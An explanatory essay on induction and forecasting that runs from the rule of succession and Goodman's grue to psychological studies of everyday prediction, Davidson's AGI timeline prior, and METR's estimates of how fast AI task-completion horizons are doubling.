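Exchangeability describes what a person knows, not a physical feature of the series, as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) emphasises. It can also be a bad assumption. Suppose one student fails five puzzles and then solves five, while another solves five and then fails five. The rule of succession gives both students a probability of 1/2 on the next puzzle, but a teacher would expect the first to do better. Any record with a trend raises this problem. A forecaster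 who draws a line through AI test scores can't treat the scores as exchangeable, but may treat their deviations from the line as exchangeable, which assumes that the line will continue.

According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti did not think rationality requires exchangeability. He also studied a weaker assumption, partial exchangeability, for cases of several kinds. With two similar coins, a person may think the order of each coin's tosses is irrelevant without thinking that a toss of one is interchangeable with a toss of the other. Tosses of one coin can still be evidence about the other, but weaker evidence than the other coin's own tosses. De Finetti saw this as reasoning by analogy.

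### The starting assumption

Exchangeability allows people to learn from a record but does not guarantee that they will. Suppose three balls are drawn from an urn, each white or black, and each of the eight possible series has probability 1/8. After two whites, only white-white-white and white-white-black remain, and they are equally probable, so the next ball is white with probability 1/2. The same is true after any record, however long the series, if all series of that length are equally probable. This assumption is exchangeable, but it amounts to being certain from the start that half the balls are white.

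Suppose instead that every proportion is equally probable. Zero, one, two and three whites in three draws then each have probability 1/4. Only one series contains three whites, so its probability is 1/4. Three series contain exactly two whites and share the 1/4 equally, so white-white-black has probability 1/12. After two whites, a third is therefore three times as probable as a black ball, and its probability is 3/4, which matches the rule of succession.

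The table compares these two assumptions with Haldane's after 100 successes in 100 trials:

| Starting assumption | Next case succeeds | Next 100 all succeed | All future cases succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every series equally probable | 0.5 | about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> | 0 |
| Every proportion equally probable | 0.990 | 0.502 | 0 |
| Half on the law, half spread over the proportions | 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

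The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of intermediate rules that, for two outcomes, add k imaginary successes and k imaginary failures to the record. Laplace's rule has k = 1. With k = 100, a record of 100 successes raises the probability of another only to 2/3. The larger k is, the less the record affects the probability.

Laplace defended his prior by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to hypotheses when there is no reason to prefer any of them. But the principle can be applied either to the series or to the proportions. Howson gives another example, in which a glass holds at least as much water as wine and at most twice as much. If every ratio of water to wine from 1 to 2 is equally probable, the chance that the ratio exceeds 3/2 is 1/2. If every ratio of wine to water from 1/2 to 1 is equally probable, that chance is 1/3. A person who knows nothing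 more about the mixture has no reason to prefer either answer.

Karl Popper argued that, on logical grounds alone, we should treat separate cases as independent, because any influence of past cases on future ones would be an extra assumption. Howson answers that independence is an assumption too. Assuming that the past has no bearing on the future takes a position on the question Hume raised.

### No free lunch

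The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, extend this point to machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who tries to predict each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule, including counter-induction, is wrong half the time.

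Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every history the same weight, which is the assumption that keeps the probability for the next case at 1/2 whatever the record. That assumption rules out learning from the start, so no algorithm can learn under it. However, they do not argue that any other weighting is correct.

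Their defence of general-purpose algorithms rests instead on the assumptions that the user supplies in the form of a model. Mathematicians can prove that an algorithm does well relative to whichever model it is given. Cross-validation, for example, is a standard method that compares models by testing them on data held back from fitting. Such proofs are enough to justify using it over a perverse version that picks the model with the worst results, but they don't show the user which models to supply.

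### Howson's partial solution

Howson reaches the same conclusion about probability in general. He accepts Hume's argument but compares probability theory to deductive logic, which shows what follows from premises without showing that they are true. In an induction, the priors are the premises. Someone who accepts the priors and the evidence would be inconsistent to reject the resulting probabilities, but probability theory can't justify the priors.

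Any prior must give zero probability to almost all possible endless series of successes and failures, however open-minded the person choosing it. At most two incompatible hypotheses can each have a probability of at least 1/2, at most three can each have at least 1/3, and so on. All the hypotheses with a probability above zero can therefore be put in a numbered list, even if the list never ends. There are too many possible series to fit in such a list.

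Priors also settle any choice between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, adapt an example of Popper's in which researchers study swans only in the American city of Raleigh. They compare the hypothesis that all swans are white with the hypothesis that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. Each white swan in Raleigh raises the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, so whichever was more probable at the start remains so. Popper called this result "shattering", and it is for anyone who hoped that evidence alone would rank the hypotheses. It is not for Howson, who expects the ranking to come partly from the priors. In practice, researchers could distinguish the two hypotheses by observing swans outside Raleigh.

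The prior can matter more than the observations when the record is short, but a long record reduces its effect. Suppose one person follows Laplace, while a more pessimistic one starts with one imaginary success and 99 imaginary failures. After ten straight successes, the first puts the probability of success on the next trial at 92% and the second at 10%. After 10,000, they put it at 99.99% and 99%. This agreement depends on both people regarding the trials as exchangeable and neither having ruled out high success rates in advance.

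### Counting the years without human-level AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied this method to a case with no successes. He asked when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much research had taken place and that AGI did not yet exist. He then asked what probability that person should have given in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

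If each year is a trial, the rule of succession treats 1956 to 2020 as 64 failures to build AGI. The chance of success is then 1/66 in the next year and about 20% over the next 16 years. Davidson rejected this answer because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, which implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their first decade. If the trials are months instead of years, the implied chance for that decade is 99%.

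He therefore chose the first-trial probability f separately. In his main version, the record begins with one imaginary success and 1/f − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the probability of success on the next trial is

1/(1/f + n)

Davidson compared AGI with other research efforts and chose values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100 for a calendar year, with 1/300 as his central estimate. With f = 1/300, the 64 failures reduce the yearly probability from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. With f = 1/2, they reduce it from 1/2 to 1/66. Someone who expected a long wait from the start learns little from 64 years without success. Davidson concluded that the failures so far were not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that anyone with a very low estimate must have started with a very low f.

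A trial need not be a year. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest system. His estimates for 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

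The estimates based on research and computation are higher because Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so the years before 2036 would contain many more trials. He then combined the three definitions and set aside some probability for AGI being impossible. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He described many of the inputs as highly subjective.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual explanation of the report, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability can be given to it. Years of research are indeed unlike draws from an urn, since researchers in 2020 could build on all the work done since 1956. Davidson accepted that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argued that f can be read as a judgement about the total effort required. For example, a value of 1/300 implies an even chance of success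 within 299 years. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. When he gave these models the same chance of success in the first 100 years as his original model, their yearly probabilities came within a factor of two of the original's after about 50 years. His argument and these results answer the objection about trials, but the judgement about f remains as uncertain as before.

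The larger limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and how much work remains. With f = 1/300, for example, the five years from 2021 to 2025 count as five more failures and lower the yearly probability from 1/364 to 1/369. They would have lowered it by the same amount if AI had made no progress in those years. Davidson meant the result as a prior that people would revise in light of the evidence he left out.

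## How people predict and choose from few cases

Davidson needed a prior, a definition of a trial and a formula to turn 64 years without AGI into a probability. People make most predictions without writing any of these down. They guess how long a queue will take or how much a film will earn, usually from a handful of cases and sometimes from one. Hume attributed such guesses to habit, but he couldn't measure how good they were. Psychologists have since measured them and found that people are excellent at some kinds of prediction and poor at others.

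### Predicting a total from one value

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from a single number. For example, they asked how much a film would take altogether if it had taken $10 million so far, and how long a poem was if a friend read out line 5. One group of 208 students made predictions about film takings, lifespans and the lengths of poems, pharaohs' reigns and marriages. The other 142 made predictions about film running times, terms in the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes, time spent on hold and the lengths of marriages. Each student saw one starting value per topic, so some predicted the lifespan of a man aged 18 and others that of a man aged 39, 61, 83 or 96.

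The researchers compared the students' median answers with Bayesian predictions. They took the priors from real records, such as the takings of 5,302 films. They also assumed that a person is equally likely to come across something at any point in its course, so the probability of meeting a man at a particular age is proportional to 1/T if he lives to age T. For an observed value t, Bayes' rule then gives

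P(T | t) ∝ P(T)/T, for T of at least t

The prediction is the median of this distribution, which the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. How the prediction depends on t varies with the shape of the prior:

| Quantity | Distribution of totals | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespans, film running times | Bell curve | Close to the average for small t, slightly above t for large t |
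| Film takings, poem lengths | Power law, with many small totals and a few enormous ones | A fixed multiple of t |
| Terms in the House, pharaohs' reigns | Erlang distribution, in which very long totals are rare | t plus a fixed amount |

A film's total earnings can be predicted by multiplying what it has earned so far by about 1.5, so a film that has earned $40 million should end up with about $60 million. People would not use this rule to predict lifespans, because it implies that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old will live to about 112.

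The students didn't make that mistake. Their median answers were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for lifespans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the House. They also predicted cake baking times well, although these follow no simple curve.

They did worse at predicting pharaohs' reigns. They correctly added a roughly fixed number of years to t, but the number was too large. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, while the distribution fitted to the real reigns has a median of about 16. For a pharaoh who has already ruled for 11 years, the real distribution gives a predicted total of about 17 years, and the students' belief gives about 23. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students thought of modern monarchs and allowed too little for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians.

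The other two topics, the length of marriages and time on hold, didn't test the students' accuracy. More than half of the students answered that marriages last forever, which made the median answer useless. The true distribution of time on hold is in dispute, so the researchers used the answers to work out what distribution the students assumed.

### Did the students reason like Bayesians?

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that everyday predictions follow the same optimal statistical principles as perception and memory. Each student gave only one answer per topic, and the researchers analysed the medians. A group's answers can reflect an accurate distribution that none of its members knows. Suppose that every student who heard about the 61-year-old man thought of one man who had lived past 61 and gave his age at death. None of them would have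 combined a prior with an observation, but their median answer would still be close to the Bayesian prediction.

Even a single person whose answers all matched the Bayesian ones might be using a shortcut, such as adding half to whatever a film has earned so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested their model in five more experiments in *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference* (2012) and again concluded that people combine prior knowledge with what they observe. That is plausible, whatever mental process people use. It also means that the students were drawing on years of memories of films, cakes and elderly relatives as well as the one new number, so they were not really predicting from one case. Their predictions were worse when they knew little about the subject, as with pharaohs.

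### Why simple rules can beat fuller models

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain how people could predict well without elaborate calculation by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that ignore some available information. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. The player ends up where the ball lands without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind.

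Take-the-best is a heuristic for comparing two things. Suppose someone wants to know which of two cities is larger. They go through a list of clues, beginning with the one that has most often given the right answer, and stop at the first clue that distinguishes the cities. If one city has a team in the top football league and the other doesn't, they choose the city with the team. Another heuristic, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each city and gives them all equal weight.

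Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared these heuristics with multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much weight to give each clue. They used 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half. On average, regression fitted the first half better than either heuristic but predicted the second half worse than both. Take-the-best predicted the second half most accurately, although it used an average of 2.4 clues per question, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

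The explanation is that a method's expected error has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Here bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average answer over all the samples it might have received. Variance is how much the answer changes from one sample to another. Noise is unpredictable variation in the cases themselves, which no method can remove.

Suppose a restaurant deserves four stars, but individual ratings scatter around four with a standard deviation of one star. One visitor reads a single review and uses its rating as an estimate. This estimate has no bias, but its variance is 1. Another visitor takes the midpoint between the review's rating and the city's average of 3.5 stars. This estimate is a quarter of a star too low on average, but its variance is only 0.25, so its expected squared error is about 0.31, compared with 1 for the first visitor's.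 If each visitor had read 100 reviews, the plain average of the reviews would be the better estimate, with an expected squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.065 for the midpoint between that average and the city's.

Gigerenzer and Brighton give a similar example with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They then invented a location whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 made better predictions there than one of degree 10, even though only the latter can match the true pattern.

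A heuristic, like the learning algorithms that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, works only if its assumptions suit the problem. Tallying does well when the clues together explain no more than half of the variation, there are ten or fewer cases per clue, and the clues overlap. Take-the-best predicted city sizes better than a neural network and several other machine-learning methods, but Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed an artificial environment where it did worse than a more complicated version of itself.

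In all the tests on real data, the new cases came from the same collection as the old ones, such as other days in the same year. The tests therefore show that simple rules are less affected by chance patterns in a small sample, but not that they predict better when conditions change. A straight line fitted to London's temperatures from January to June has low variance, but it wrongly predicts that December will be hotter than June.

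### Faith in small samples

People often treat chance results in a small sample as meaningful, even if they have studied statistics. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports how 84 professional psychologists answered a questionnaire about research decisions. One question, which opens the reprint (Tversky and Kahneman, 1982), described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed a theory with a statistically significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero. Respondents were asked to estimate the probability that a further 10 people, analysed separately, would also produce a significant result by a one-tailed test.

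The median answer was 0.85, but the correct answer is slightly below one half. Even if the true effect is exactly as large as it first appeared, halving the number of people divides the expected result by √2, to 1.58 standard errors, which is just under the 1.64 that the one-tailed test requires.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that a researcher with this faith in small samples "has undue confidence in early trends" (quoted in Effectiviology's *The Law of Small Numbers*). They explained that experience doesn't correct this faith because, when a second experiment disagrees with the first, the researcher finds some cause for the difference, such as a change in the participants, and so never learns how much results vary by chance.

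The belief that a few cases will closely reflect the process behind them can lead to opposite predictions. A gambler who is sure that a coin is fair expects a short series to contain about as many heads as tails, and so bets on tails after three heads. An investor who doesn't know how skilled fund managers are sees one beat the market three years in a row and concludes that the manager is talented. But if 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 125 of them would beat it three years in a row by luck.

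These mistakes seem hard to reconcile with the students' good predictions about films and cakes. In *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, Schulze and Hertwig discuss the similar puzzle of why babies look like capable intuitive statisticians while adults often look like poor ones. The gap in their title is between learning from experience and learning from a description. The students had come across many films, whereas the psychologists had to answer from a few numbers on a page. But learning from experience also has a weakness, because experience contains few rare events.

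### Rare events

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between two options. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, before making one choice for real money. Each point was worth two cents. In four of the six problems, the students chose between a gamble and a sure amount:

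| Gamble | Sure amount | Chose the gamble after a description | Chose the gamble after experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

In every row, the students who learned from experience chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. In the third row, for example, most students who had read about the 10% chance of a large loss paid to avoid it, but most who had only pressed the buttons took the risk. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

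Much of the difference came from short searches. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem. In small samples, people are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a button that pays out 10% of the time, about 392 will see fewer than the expected two payouts and 323 will see more. In the experiment, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. The students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, compared with only 59% for the first half.

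Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this reflects the samples people see, not how they weigh what they know. A student who has never seen the large loss has no reason to worry about it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error is not the whole explanation. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, found support for both sides in more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when the samples matched the true probabilities. In 36% of the trials where people decided when to stop sampling, at least one possible outcome never appeared.

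The gap is also smaller than the first study suggested. On the measure closest to that of Hertwig and colleagues, it averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points for choices between a gamble and a sure amount, and grew as the event became rarer, but it nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. In a supplementary experiment to *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices*, 48% of choices after a description were consistent with overweighting rare events, compared with 43% after experience. People who learn from experience do tend to neglect rare events, but how much depends heavily on the type of choice.

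The objection about sampling matters for theories of the mind, but it is little help to someone who has to decide. Hertwig and colleagues mention a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who has given it to 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen it cause a seizure. Parents who read the figure and a doctor who remembers 1,000 healthy children may disagree about the risk, even though neither has reasoned badly.

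Laplace's rule of succession never gives an unseen outcome a probability of zero, but it works only for someone who knows that the outcome is possible. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, the median student pressed that button seven times, and 18 of the 25 students never saw a win. After seven draws without a win, the rule gives a probability of 1/9 for a win on the next, which is close to the truth. Those 18 students could not have applied it, because they had seen only zeros and had no second outcome to assign a probability to.

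### Exponential growth

Many people also underestimate exponential growth. If an epidemic doubles every three days, 100 cases become 102,400 in 30 days. Someone who sees that the last three days added 50 cases, and expects the same increase every three days, will predict 600. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied this kind of error in 1975, and other researchers studied it again during the COVID-19 pandemic.

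In 1983, Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to predict food prices from a table of the previous four years' prices, which rose exponentially. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, report that both groups' predictions were too low, but that the Israelis' errors were much smaller. Keren attributed this difference to the much higher inflation Israelis had lived through.

If Keren was right, experience can reduce the bias. But people may underestimate future prices either because they misjudge the arithmetic of constant percentage growth or because they doubt that the growth will last. Keren's comparison doesn't show whether Israelis were better at the arithmetic or simply more willing to believe that inflation would continue. A question about compound interest at a guaranteed rate would test the arithmetic alone, because nobody has to judge whether the growth will continue.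 At 7% a year, savings grow to 7.6 times their original value in 30 years, whereas adding 7% of the original amount each year gives only 3.1 times.

### Damped trends

Doubt about whether growth will last also affects forecasts of ordinary trends. When people extend a graph by eye, their forecasts usually fall below a rising trend line and above a falling one. Psychologists call this trend damping. The usual explanation was that people start from the last point on the graph and adjust too little for the trend.

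Harvey and Reimers tested this explanation in three online experiments. In the first, people saw graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and predicted the next eight. Sales growth was speeding up in some graphs and levelling off in others. The analysis covered 662 people, who each saw 20 graphs. They mostly predicted too little growth for the steeper curves, but too much for curves that were levelling off sharply. In the second, 243 people predicted too little growth for steep straight lines and too much for shallow ones. Adjusting too little can't explain forecasts that are too high on a rising line.

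People also predicted higher values for the same line if the other graphs in the session were steep. Damping might therefore have been an artefact of showing people a mixture of trends, so in the third experiment Harvey and Reimers gave each person a single graph. The 965 people in the analysis still predicted too little growth for straight and accelerating series, and slightly too much for those that were levelling off.

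Harvey and Reimers conclude that people adjust their forecast of each trend towards the kind of growth they are used to. In nature, growth usually speeds up at first and then slows as resources run out, so a steep trend is likely to become less steep. On this view, damping a forecast is sensible, and in experiments it looks like an error only because the researchers generate the future values from the same formula as the past ones.

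Tests of statistical forecasts independently support damping, which means assuming that a trend will gradually level off. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) compared methods on 1,001 real series and found that a method with damping was more accurate than one that extended trends in a straight line, particularly for the distant future. Harvey and Reimers cite a later comparison on 3,003 series with the same result. If sales rose by 10 units last year, a straight line adds 50 units over the next five years. If each year's increase is instead 80% of the one before, the five-year total is about 27 units, and the increases can never add up to more than 40, however far ahead the forecast goes.

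This evidence shows that damping works on average, but not that people damp by the right amount or know which trends to leave alone. Harvey and Reimers didn't measure the growth rates their participants were used to, and they admit that how much people will damp is hard to predict without them. Their account correctly predicted in advance that people would overestimate trends that were levelling off, which the older explanation couldn't do. Keren's comparison is the most direct evidence that damping depends on experience, but Canada and Israel differed in other ways besides their inflation rates.

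### A technology that grows fast and seldom fails

Everyday induction works well for films and cakes because people have seen many of them from beginning to end, the next film resembles earlier ones, and a bad guess soon becomes obvious. For example, a cook who takes a cake out too early finds out the same day.

Nobody has seen advanced AI develop from start to finish, so people have to base their expectations on other technologies, much as the students may have based theirs on modern monarchs. The students' comparison was at least close to what they were predicting. Someone forecasting AI has to decide whether electricity, computers or nuclear power is the right comparison, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was good.

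The psychological evidence does not settle whether people will overestimate or underestimate the growth. Damping and exponential growth bias lead to forecasts that are too low if the growth continues. Faith in small samples leads people to trust a few steep years too much. The other graphs people have been looking at can also change their forecasts, so a forecaster who works with exponential curves may expect more growth from the same data than one who works with mature industries.

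Misjudgements of rare failures are easier to predict. Suppose a technology has never failed and its use doubles every year. Next year will then contain about as many uses as all previous years combined, so on Laplace's assumptions the chance of a year without failure is only about one in two, however long the clean record is. If use grows tenfold every year, the chance is about one in ten. Haldane's prior gives much better odds, but only because it assigns a probability of one half to the technology being unable to fail, which is too high for most complex machines.

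Most users of a technology would notice nothing even after failures began. If one use in 100,000 causes serious harm, a person who has used the technology 1,000 times has a 99% chance of having seen no harm. Their confidence is consistent with their own experience, but a million such people would together have seen about 10,000 failures. Pooled records can show users the failures they haven't experienced themselves, including kinds they would never have thought to count.

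## Choosing which pattern to project

Pooled records give forecasters more cases, but they still have to decide which pattern in those cases will continue. Hume's uniformity principle can't settle this, because any set of observations fits many patterns, which lead to different predictions and can't all continue. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called the problem of choosing among them the new riddle of induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). It differs from Hume's question, which was why anyone should expect past regularities to continue at all.

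### Grue

Goodman's example defines an invented word, "grue", using a future date such as 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

An object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so this evidence supports the conclusion that all emeralds are grue just as well as the conclusion that all emeralds are green. If they are all grue, an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be blue. No emerald has to change colour, because one examined in 2029 stays green and the one still underground was blue all along. Collecting more emeralds before 2030 doesn't help, because each green one fits both conclusions.

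Goodman's point was that a sensible induction and an absurd one can have exactly the same form, so the form can't be what makes an induction good. The emeralds of 2031 will resemble earlier ones if they are green, but also if they are grue. We therefore can't predict anything from "the future will resemble the past" until we choose the respects in which it will.

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date, while "green" can be defined without one. Goodman replied with another invented word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before 2030 if they are blue, and to everything else if it is green. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before then. Critics add that people can see that a stone is green without checking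 the date. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the properties people can recognise at sight should be the ones that last.

### Entrenchment

Goodman argued that people should prefer the terms they have successfully used in earlier predictions. They have often predicted that unseen things would be green and have never predicted that anything would be grue, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, people should reject the one with the less entrenched terms. This rule still allows new scientific terms, because they can inherit some entrenchment from related terms that people already use.

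Goodman's rule comes close to Hume's appeal to custom. It describes which patterns people extend, but gives no reason to think that the patterns their words pick out will continue. A community that had always spoken of grue would have an equally successful record so far, and by the same rule, its members should expect blue emeralds. Goodman accepted much of this. He thought a rule of induction needs no justification beyond its fit with the particular inferences people accept after reflection.

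John Norton holds that facts about the subject matter justify each induction, which suggests a different answer. A gemmologist would reply that traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, so a stone of the same composition should have the same colour. But someone who insists on grue can restate the chemistry too, by claiming that chromium has always made emeralds grue. Facts about the subject therefore narrow the choice only for people who already agree on how to describe them.

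Entrenchment is more useful for dismissing strange hypotheses than for deciding between ordinary ones. It gives forecasters a reason to ignore the theory that AI will improve steadily until 1 January 2030 and then stop. But it doesn't help them choose between an exponential curve and a sigmoid, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because engineers have successfully used both for generations.

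### Simplicity

Many people would say instead that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis. Scientists often appeal to simplicity when they fit curves, because the data alone never pick out one curve. Suppose a curve passes exactly through three points, at times 1, 2 and 3. Another curve that fits just as well is

new curve = old curve + c(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

for any number c. The added term is zero at all three points, but changes the prediction for time 4 by 6c, so a forecaster can get any prediction at all by choosing c.

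The usual remedy is to prefer the curve with the fewest parameters, meaning numbers that the forecaster adjusts to fit the data. Gigerenzer and Brighton's temperature curves gave a practical reason for doing so, since curves with many parameters also fit the chance features of a small sample. But counting parameters doesn't always identify a single winner. Suppose one AI model can manage tasks that take a person one hour, and a model seven months later can manage two-hour tasks. A straight line through these two points has two parameters, but its forecasts depend on the scale:

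| Quantity that changes in a straight line | Forecast after 7 more months | Forecast after 14 more months |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Logarithm of hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 divided by hours | Infinite | No meaningful forecast |

Goodman's reply about "green" and "grue" applies here too. Which pattern is simplest depends on the language, or here the units, that people use to describe it. Solomonoff induction, which measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a computer program, reduces but does not remove this difficulty. Switching to another programming language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when the record is long enough but can decide the result when it is short.

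### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI model completes successfully half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can manage, not how long it works on them, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

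The researchers first timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took about a second, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four. Others took eight hours or more, such as writing specialised code to make a financial program run 30 times faster. Most of the people had several years of professional experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length.

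Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log h − log t)</sup>)

Here h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. On its curve, the probability of success was 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes and 20% for tasks of about four hours.

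Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the 13 models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth in the horizon itself. The slope corresponds to one doubling every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. A note from METR (2026) gives a single horizon error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and its author could not tell whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that mattered most for new models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. But an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged.

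ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by reanalysing the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, in which case the errors would grow with task length and the slope of the trend would be wrong too.

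A separate issue is that METR measures task length on a logarithmic scale of human time, and equal steps on that scale may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming the steps are equal. They found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's curves did.

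Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the most capable models passed through most of the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so their speed there is weak evidence about how fast later models will get through harder stretches. Someone who extended a straight line in difficulty, rather than in the logarithm of human time, could reach a different forecast from the same test results.

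### From seven months to 3.6

Even on METR's scale, the doubling time depends on which models and tasks the forecaster includes. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a further update with new, harder tasks. The main estimates are:

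| Published | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (7.0 months) |
| March 2025 | 2024 only | 104 days (3.4 months) |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Recent public models | About 3.6 months |

The November 2026 estimate of the doubling time is about half the seven-month figure that Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025. But they had already found a doubling time of about three and a half months for the models of 2024. They gave more weight to the long-run figure because they had so few recent models, and said that the trend might have accelerated. The latest estimate falls between the two that METR obtained in January, one from models since 2023 and the other from models since 2024.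 It therefore confirms that growth since 2023 has been faster than the seven-month trend, but not that growth sped up again during 2026.

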